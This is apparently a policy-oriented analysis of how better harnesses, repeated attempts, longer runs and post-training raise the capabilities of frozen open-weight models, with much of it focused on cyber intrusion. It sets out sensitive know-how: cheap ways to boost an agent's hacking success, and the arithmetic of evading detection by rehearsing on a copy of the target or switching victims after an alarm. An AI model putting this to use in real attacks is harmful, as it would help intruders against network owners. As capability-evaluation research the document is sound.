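A gain of ten points on one benchmark may be trivial and on another enormous. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. Let *p*(*C*) be the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, and *p**(*C*) its performance with the technique added. Then find the amount *C*′ for which *p*(*C*′) = *p**(*C*), and

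compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points in its model family. A new harness raises the model's score to 54%. Gaining those 14 points through training would take 10<sup>14/20</sup> times as much compute, or about 5 times. This multiple depends on how much the benchmark score rises with training compute. If a tenfold increase added 40 points, the same harness would be equivalent to only 10<sup>14/40</sup> times as much compute, or about 2.2 times.

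Researchers seldom have a whole family of models to compare, so Davidson and colleagues mostly estimated lower limits on the gain. Toolformer, the model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

Toolformer involved a small change to the model's weights, but other methods in the survey needed no training. Showing the model a few solved examples improved results on one language benchmark as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, though the gain was smaller on others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks. An agent system called LATS gave a gain equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute on short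 programming problems, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

Multiplying these numbers together would be a mistake, because several of the techniques overlap and Davidson and colleagues couldn't say how much they would add in combination. Applying them to a model from 2027 would also be a mistake, because the comparison was with models that answered in one go. Developers have since trained their models to reason in steps and call tools, so much of what a harness added in 2023 is now in the weights before release.

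### When both harnesses are already good

The gains so far mostly came from replacing a simple harness with a better one. Comparisons between finished products show much smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

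Each harness also typically failed in the same way with both models. Goose runs usually failed through faulty reasoning. OpenHands runs failed at checking the result or ran out of turns, and OpenCode runs sat idle until time ran out. Vats and Golev take this as a sign that the failures come from the harness. That fits the idea that a harness is a set of repairs, with each product including some and lacking others.

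However, they ran each combination only once per task, and an agent can act differently from one run to the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models, most of them open, in three widely used harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical case, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

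No harness was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't let the model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led one of the other two by 14 points.

The model made far more difference than the harness. Across three harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved 10 to 15.

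Other sources give the harness a much larger role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, among leading models, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. They cite cases where changing the harness shifted scores by up to 15 points for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, and by nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini on a smaller version of that benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that, after controlling for price and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

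Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each study compares. Gundlach and colleagues compared one general-purpose harness with others mostly designed for a particular benchmark, and they warn that the specialised ones may not work as well elsewhere. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also make a large difference. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Differences of 30 or 40 points mostly reflect how badly a mismatched harness can do, so they aren't evidence that a good one can still improve by that much.

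Gundlach and colleagues also found that the same change of harness can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, moving from the general harness to one built for research questions made some models cheaper and more accurate, while others lost accuracy, cost more, or both. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a harness that lets the model debug its own program helped every model they compared. Seeing error messages is useful to almost any model, but a particular way of dividing up a research question helps some models and hinders others. The most popular harness in 2030 may therefore not suit an old model.

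Using several harnesses may still help. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) describes a test of four small open models in five harnesses on 413 software issues. Each harness solved some issues that no other did. With the Qwen model, two harnesses solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. However, Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solves change from run to run, so much of this benefit may come from having more attempts.

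A new harness can also help by lowering costs. If the model solves the same share of tasks with a quarter of the tokens, the same budget pays for four times as many attempts.

### Old weights in newer harnesses

Most of these studies pair recent models with recent harnesses, whereas the question for a frozen stock is what happens as the weights age. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, come closer to answering it. They built a harness in 2026 and ran it with, among others, the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had published in spring 2025. The task was to turn a problem described in words, such as how to schedule deliveries, into a program that finds the best solution. In the simple version, the model wrote the program once. In the harness, it could run the program, read the errors and revise it. The averages over nine benchmarks, in per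 cent, were:

| Model | One answer | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5 | 72.5 |

The jump of almost 50 points for Qwen3-14B is misleading. Its single answers scored far below those of the smaller 8B model, which suggests a trivial problem, such as the format of its answers. The gains of 12 and 7 points for the 4B and 8B models better indicate what the harness adds. The smallest model gained nothing, since it could hardly write a working program.

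With the harness, the 8B model from 2025 did almost as well as Qwen3.6-27B did without it, even though Qwen3.6-27B is a generation newer and has more than three times as many parameters. When the newer model used the harness too, it gained 6 points and moved ahead again. The harness makes the old model more capable, but a defender who uses the same harness with the newer model is still better off.

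Luo and colleagues compared a 2026 harness with almost no harness. Finding out whether gains add up over time requires comparing successive versions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, in order. Each release ran with the same open model from 2025, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task.

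The success rate fluctuated around an average of 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how results reach the model, raised token use by 52% and left the success rate unchanged at 26%. Releases that mostly added features tended to solve more tasks, but later changes didn't preserve those gains.

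This is the most direct evidence on whether harness gains accumulate, and it suggests that they do not. But it covers only one harness over a period of months, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a slow improvement of a few points. Qwen Code's developers were also serving many users and several models, so they had little reason to improve this one's performance further. A restriction regime would give developers more reason to do so. If no better open model were coming, those who now adapt their software to each new release would have years to improve it for the old ones.

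Even so, there are reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Imagine a model that solves half of a set of tasks. It fails 20% for reasons that a harness could repair and 30% because it lacks the skill. If each generation of harness repairs half of the repairable failures that remain, the success rate goes from 50% to 60%, then to 65% and 67.5%, and never passes 70%. In general, after *n* generations it is

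*s*<sub>n</sub> = *s*<sub>max</sub> − (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate, *s*<sub>max</sub> the limit set by the weights, and *r* the share of the remaining repairable failures that each generation fixes. The plateaus in *HarnessX* look like this, and so does the small advantage of Park and colleagues' automatic search over a harness that experts had already tuned.

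A newer harness can also make a model perform worse. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lose as much as 29 points when moved to another. Developers increasingly train models together with their own harness, so a future harness for such a model may have to imitate the tools the model was trained with.

The strongest argument for continued gains is that small failures compound over long tasks. An agent that makes an unrecoverable error in 2% of its steps completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time. A harness that halves the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%. On a five-step task, the same improvement would raise success only from 90% to 95%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The bug repairs in SWE-bench are short compared with a 20-hour intrusion into a company network, so a harness that looks no better on SWE-bench might still get an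 old model noticeably further through a long attack.

On tasks like these, it is reasonable to expect a better harness to give strong models a one-time gain of about 10 points over a plain one. Park and colleagues measured a gain of that size on tasks their system had never worked on. Small models may gain more. Most of the improvement uses technology that already existed when the model came out, and needs only someone willing to study the model's failures. A government that wants to know how dangerous a stock will become could therefore do this work before the restriction starts, and learn much of what the models could later do with better harnesses.

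## What more attempts and longer runs add

A user can also pay for more computing without changing the harness, by running the model more times or letting each run last longer. Where success is easy to recognise, this has raised success rates by 10 to 40 percentage points with no change to the weights. It adds much less where wrong results are hard to tell from right ones, or where each failure warns the victim.

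There are four common ways to use the extra computing. *Repeated attempts* start the same task from scratch many times. *Longer reasoning* lets the model write more intermediate steps before each answer or command. A *longer run* gives an agent more commands before it has to stop, so it can explore and fix its mistakes. *Parallel agents* work at the same time. They may divide a task, or each may try all of it, which amounts to repeated attempts in less time.

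### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive its value for a single task. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

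pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that solves a task 1% of the time fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. It therefore solves the task at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. If its chance of success on each attempt is zero, its chance of ever solving the task stays zero no matter how many attempts it makes.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they run the model *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* of those runs would include a success:

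pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%.

For a single task, the chance of total failure shrinks very fast as attempts are added. The average over many tasks rises much more slowly, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equally large groups of tasks, with the success rates below (all figures in per cent):

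| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average: 12.8** | **27.6** | **43.2** | **65.8** |

If every task had the average success rate of 12.8%, ten attempts would solve about 75% of them and a hundred would solve practically all. In the mixed benchmark, ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy group, and further gains come only from tasks that the model rarely solves. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings within reach tasks that the model is ten times less likely to solve on the first try. The share of tasks solved therefore rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase, until only the impossible tasks are left.

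Real benchmarks show this pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solved school competition problems 27% of the time on average. Its measured success rates imply that ten attempts would solve 61% of the problems, compared with 96% if all were equally hard, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to Gemma-7B, another small model, would not have helped much, since it tended to fail on the same problems.

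*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated attempts a research topic, and its experiments used open models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of software repair tasks with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system of the time, which used closed models, solved 43% with one attempt. On programming contest problems, the tiny Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none with 10,000.

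### Knowing which attempt worked

Someone still has to identify the successful attempt. Brown and colleagues counted a software repair as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the project's own tests. For mathematics problems without such a test, they had to choose among the answers by majority vote or by using another model to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best of these methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

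A formula by Iyengar shows how much damage an unreliable checker does. Let *f* be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong attempt, and suppose for simplicity that it accepts every correct one. The user makes *k* attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The chance that it is correct is

*S*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>), where *s* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

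Here *s* is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. As *k* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches the ceiling *p*/*s*. With a checker that wrongly accepts 10% of bad attempts, the ceiling is 91% for a task that the model solves half the time, but only 9% for a task that it solves 1% of the time. If the checker wrongly accepts only 1% of bad attempts, the ceiling for the harder task is still only about 50%. The checker's mistakes therefore lower the ceiling most on hard tasks, which are the ones that need many attempts.

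*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about programs checked by incomplete tests. It finds that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when wrong answers carry a penalty. Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because judges make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on mathematics answers, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six out of eight language models acting as judges.

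For the open models of 2026, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, measured what a perfect checker is worth. They made eight attempts at each of the 500 bug repairs in SWE-bench Verified and compared three ways of choosing one. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Random choice | Best judge | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6 | 67.6 | 76.2 |
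| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.5 | 71.4 | 78.6 |

The paper's own judging method did best, capturing about half of the possible gain. In this method, a model judge scores unfinished attempts against a list of criteria and continues only the promising ones. A stronger model had helped to write lessons for the judge, so a frozen stock without that help might do somewhat worse. One older judging method did no better than random choice with either model.

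Extra attempts therefore help much more with some kinds of harm than with others. When an agent tries to break into a computer, it can usually tell at once whether it worked, because success gives it a file or access that the program should have refused. The agent can check this by itself and keep trying for hours.

There is no such signal for a laboratory protocol. A model can write a thousand versions cheaply, but somebody has to buy materials and spend weeks at the bench to test one, and a failed experiment may not reveal which step was wrong. A plan for an accounting fraud can look sound until an auditor examines the books a year later. In both cases the user has to choose a version by judgement, so a thousand attempts are little better than ten. Mass scams are an exception, because each message goes to a new victim and a payment shows that it worked.

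*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models on seven benchmarks with far more computing than usual. One benchmark, HealthBench, covers medical advice, which is hard to check, and graders score the answers against criteria written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Splitting the largest budget into ten shorter runs gave a 78% chance of at least one good answer, compared with 50% for a single long run, but the doctors' criteria were needed to identify the good answer.

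McFadyen and colleagues also tested directly how much feedback helps, using expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Resubmitting added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right.

### When each failure warns the defender

The formula for pass@*k* also holds only if a failed attempt changes nothing. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. Attackers who have a copy of a program can take it apart as often as they need to, and they can keep guessing at a stolen, scrambled password for as long as they have computing power. But a live login page may lock the account after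 a few wrong guesses, and a website may block the address a failed attack came from.

The arithmetic is the same as for the unreliable checker. Let *q* be the probability that a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good. The attacker keeps trying until something works or the alarm goes off, so the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*))

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred undisturbed attempts. If each failure has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign, the chance of success is at most 9%, however many attempts the attacker can afford. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending it, the chance of success is at most 2%. Cheaper computing doesn't change these limits, because alarms, not money, limit the number of attempts.

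*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. If K3's true success rate is 10% (a single success is thin evidence), ten attempts would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one attempt by the best closed models. This assumes that the network is reset after each attempt, as in a laboratory. If each failure on a live network had a 50% chance of exposing the intruder and ending the attack, K3's chance of success would be about 18%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has described attacks by current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, so the chance of exposure may well be high.

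Attackers can get around this by building a copy of the target's systems, practising on it, and attacking the real systems only once. They can also move on to another victim after each alarm, which works for criminals who will rob anyone but not for spies who want one particular network.

### What a small fixed budget buys

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an open agent with very little money and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, in an existing harness for security puzzles. The tasks came from a hacking competition for high school students, and solving each one meant finding a short hidden text called a flag. After removing ten broken tasks, they kept 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt.

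The budget was eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. That cost less than $36 for the whole test set, or about a dollar per task. Wei and colleagues compared five ways of spending it:

| Method | Changes the weights? | What the budget allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | No | Up to 33 attempts |
| Allow more rounds of commands per attempt | No | 40 rounds, after which more brought no gain |
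| Rewrite the task instructions after each failure | No | Up to 15 revisions |
| Rewrite the agent's workflow on the practice tasks | No | About two hours per revision |
| Train the model on its own successes | Yes | One round of training and up to 3 attempts |

The best result came from rewriting the instructions after each failure. The agent solved over 81% of the tasks, more than 40% above the starting rate. The same model read the record of each failed attempt and noted what to stop doing and what to try next, and the next attempt began with these notes. This took only one extra call to the model per attempt and worked better than plain repetition, because later attempts drew on earlier ones and avoided known dead ends.

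So the largest gain in the study is available with frozen models. Training on 33 successful runs helped on new tasks, but it used most of the budget. It also made the model's attempts more similar, especially with longer training, which reduces the benefit of repeated attempts.

The result applies to puzzles that an attacker can restart at will and whose flags clearly show success. If the target retains the effects of earlier attempts, the attacker gets only one attempt and can improve the odds only with more rounds, a better workflow or training. The puzzles were also easy, and the model was weak by today's standards. The 40% is good evidence that evaluators who test a model once, with a fixed prompt, will underestimate it, but weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would gain on a hard intrusion.

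### Longer runs

Repeated short attempts can't replace a long run if a task takes many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how many tokens agents need for security and software tasks with how long the same tasks take skilled people. A task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. An agent that has to stop after a million tokens will therefore fail most week-long tasks, even if it gets a hundred attempts at each.

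Raising the token limit can reveal much more ability. AISI found that with 2.5 million tokens, one recent closed model could complete security tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it reached the same success rate on tasks about 4 hours long. GLM-5.2 had matched the same closed models at both limits, so it probably gains about as much from longer runs as they do.

For a fixed total token budget, whether one long run or several short ones work better depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs overtook one long run on Humanity's Last Exam once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes, the total budget had to reach at least 23 million tokens. With smaller budgets, the short runs ended before making meaningful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and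 for a few combinations of model and benchmark, splitting it made the results worse.

How much a model gains from a long run depends on its weights. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that older models' performance levelled off early because they lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes. Leading models released since November 2025 make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, at an average cost of about $10 per run. A stock frozen in 2024 would therefore have gained much less from cheap computing than one frozen now.

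The open models of 2026 share this ability to some degree. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, three times on each of 39 security puzzles from professional competitions. It solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Most models stopped improving after about 50 commands, but V4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after 800. The closed GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% and averaged about 21 commands per run, compared with 145 for V4 Flash. V4 Flash made up for much of its lower skill by running more commands, which would be conspicuous on a guarded network.

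Limits on the length of a run can hide how good open models are. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and 7 closed models on a security benchmark. The benchmark's standard rules give zero to any run that exceeds a set number of messages, even if it had already completed part of the task. When every model had enough messages to finish, the two best open models did at least as well as the two best closed ones.

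Defenders may gain less from extra computing than attackers. Kassianik and colleagues also had the agents answer 31 questions about recorded break-ins by searching through logs. Doubling V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had missed the important clue. The result is tentative because it comes from one old public dataset and some runs hit a limit on messages. If it holds more widely, falling prices will help attackers who use old models more than defenders who use the same models to investigate attacks.

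Extra inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run, but it takes a lot. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that matching a model trained with ten times as much compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute per task, and matching one trained with a hundred times as much takes about 630 times. This works only up to a point, because performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period that MIRI examined. Models with less training gain more from extra tokens on easy tasks, while models with more training gain more on long and hard ones, so extra inference compute is least effective as a substitute for training on the tasks where it would matter most.

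## What stays out of reach without new training

More attempts don't help with a task the model has no chance of completing. A better harness might make success possible, but in experiments so far, better harnesses have mostly raised success rates on tasks the model could already sometimes solve. The exceptions are cases where the old harness kept the model from information or tools it needed. Further training of existing weights has had much larger effects, and it costs far less than building a new model. People designing a restriction regime therefore have to decide whether to stop this training too.

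### Reliability and reach

A harness can raise a score by improving *reliability*, so the model succeeds more often on tasks it already solved sometimes. It can also extend the model's *reach*, so the model solves tasks it never solved before. Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other five, for an average of 25%. One new harness makes the model solve the first five every time. A second leaves its performance on those five unchanged but lets it solve the other five half the time. Both raise the average to 50%, but after many attempts the model will have solved only five tasks with the first harness and all ten with the second.

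Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. In each search, a coding agent, Claude Opus 5, read earlier harnesses, their scores and the records of their runs, then wrote new ones. Each search produced up to 40 harnesses, and the researchers chose one using tasks that were not in the final test. The tested model's weights never changed.

They then ran three combinations on the same test tasks, 64 or 128 times per task: the model with its original harness, the model with the optimized harness, and a stronger reference (usually a larger model from the same family) with the original harness. For each combination, they compared pass@1 with pass@64 or pass@128.

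For three sets of text problems, the model was OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B and the reference was GPT-OSS-120B, which has six times as many parameters. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Attempts | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimized harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charges in a legal case (LawBench) | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
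| Diagnosing an illness from its symptoms | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Naming the starting chemicals of a reaction | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimized harness scored 16 points higher than the large one on a single attempt. That lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 attempts the small model was 4 points behind. The small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once with the original harness, and it solved 49 of those and 7 others with the optimized one. Of the 25 points it gained on single attempts, 21 came from cases it had already solved at least once with the original harness.

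A harness for the larger, 120B model had a similar effect. It raised the model's single-attempt score on LawBench from 28.0% to 38.7%, while the score at 64 attempts fell from 60% to 59%.

A model may be able to solve a task even if it fails 64 attempts. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Some of the 7 newly solved cases were therefore probably already solvable, and the model could probably still solve some of the 4 it stopped solving.

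### The hard tasks

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different encyclopedia articles. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. They ran the search twice, and with both resulting harnesses the small model outscored the large one on single attempts across all 300 test questions.

The small model's advantage disappeared on the questions that the benchmark labels as hard. With the original harness, it solved 70.7% of them at least once in 128 attempts. With the optimized harnesses, it solved between 70.7% and 73.2%, while the large model solved 78.0%. Kim and colleagues examined all 40 harnesses from one search and found that the small model scored below the large one on hard questions with every harness, at any number of attempts. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised the small model's single-attempt score from 56.9% to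 59.3%, almost level with the large model's 59.5%, but the small model solved no more questions in 128 attempts than before.

These percentages come from only 41 hard questions. The small model solved 29 or 30 and the large model solved 32, so the small model fell short by two or three questions. Testing 40 harnesses adds less evidence than it appears to, because they all used the same 41 questions.

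AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, gave a more hopeful result for optimized harnesses. GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort solved 52 of the 63 hard tasks at least once with the original harness, and 56 or 58 with the optimized ones. The reference, the same model at high effort, also solved 58, and no optimized harness beat it on hard tasks at any number of attempts. Anyone can run old weights at high effort, so a frozen stock can reach the reference's score too.

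Optimized harnesses can also reduce the number of tasks a model can solve when the work is unlike what they were optimized for. On three other classification benchmarks, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the harness from the text problems than with the plain one. This was partly because the harness's code picked a prompt for bank enquiries that allowed several answers, which suits a legal case with several charges. Each enquiry had exactly one correct label, so the extra answers made the response wrong.

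### When a harness does open new tasks

One HotpotQA question required an article about the film producer George Litto. The original harness made two searches, but the second only restated the question. The article never appeared in 128 attempts, and the model answered that the producer of *Blow Out* was not in its sources. The optimized harness used its second search to look up what the first had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

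The model could answer correctly with its existing weights once it had the article, but the old harness never fetched it. More attempts with that harness would not have helped, because each one repeated the same poor search. A better harness can produce this kind of gain wherever the old one fails to supply something the model could use. This may explain another result from Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions at least once, while the 120B model with the original harness solved 85.3%.

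Unfamiliar environments leave more room for such gains than routine work does. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness search with plain retries on the same budget, using closed models. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, five rounds of harness search solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, averaged over three models. Five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and five attempts that each built on the last solved 87.1%. On 34 tasks that the search had not used, the new harnesses averaged 63.2%, the same as the original harness.

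The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with people. Wang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its own harness while playing, within a budget of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or marked routes already explored. With these tools, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 100% in one game where it had scored at most 11.8% with any other harness.

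Breaking into an unfamiliar computer network resembles these games in that the intruder has to work out the layout, gets constant feedback, and benefits from keeping good records. A harness could therefore improve a model's performance more on intrusions than on Terminal-Bench. A harness of this kind might also get GLM-5.2 past the point where it stalled in AISI's simulated attack, unless the model lacks the skill for that step.

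Greater reliability can also bring long jobs within a model's reach, because small improvements at each step compound, even if no single step is newly possible. However, the model still can't finish a job if it has no chance of completing a required step.

This evidence is limited because Kim and colleagues tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest open models of late 2026, and none of their tasks involved hacking. Harness search is also a young technique. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) finds that giving existing search methods more tasks to learn from doesn't consistently produce better harnesses. Future methods may make better use of the extra tasks, so 40 harnesses from a 2026 search don't show how good a harness for these weights could get.

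### What more training did to the same base model

A base model is the product of pre-training, before post-training turns it into a useful agent. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, with the same architecture and 753 billion parameters. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3."

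The card gives these scores, in per cent except for ExploitGym:

| Benchmark | Work tested | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line jobs | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Building working attacks (solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same | 39 | 130 |
| DeepSWE | Software changes | 46.2 | 66.9 |
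| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |

Post-training multiplied the Terminal-Bench 3.0 score by six and more than doubled the ExploitBench score. A good harness typically adds about 10 points over a plain one, though researchers measured that on other tasks. The training gains also came quickly. CAISI dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026, and Axios reported on GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August, but Z.ai may have begun the new training before June.

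ExploitGym allows a direct comparison between more training and more inference compute. Tripling the time limit from two hours to six let GLM-5.2 solve 10 more tasks. Post-training let GLM-5.3 solve 76 more tasks than GLM-5.2 in two hours. If each further tripling raised GLM-5.2's total by the same percentage, it would need about 40 times the six-hour limit to match GLM-5.3's 105 tasks. If each tripling added only another 10 tasks, it would need about 1,400 times the limit. Two measurements are too few to choose between these estimates, but either would cost far more than a casual attacker would pay.

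Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. It tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the Claude Code harness, but the card doesn't name the harness behind GLM-5.2's score, so part of that gain might come from a change of harness. The starting figure looks sound, since CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also supports a real improvement, reporting that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an outside measure, Artificial Analysis' index, 7 points more than GLM-5.2.

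According to the same article, Z.ai did this by having the model practise in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Staff could not build enough of them by hand, so agents built many. In one exercise, the model was given a machine learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training program had slowed down, fix the problem and prove the fix worked. Programs graded the results, and Z.ai used a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The model got better at finding security flaws, which it had practised. It also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not planned.

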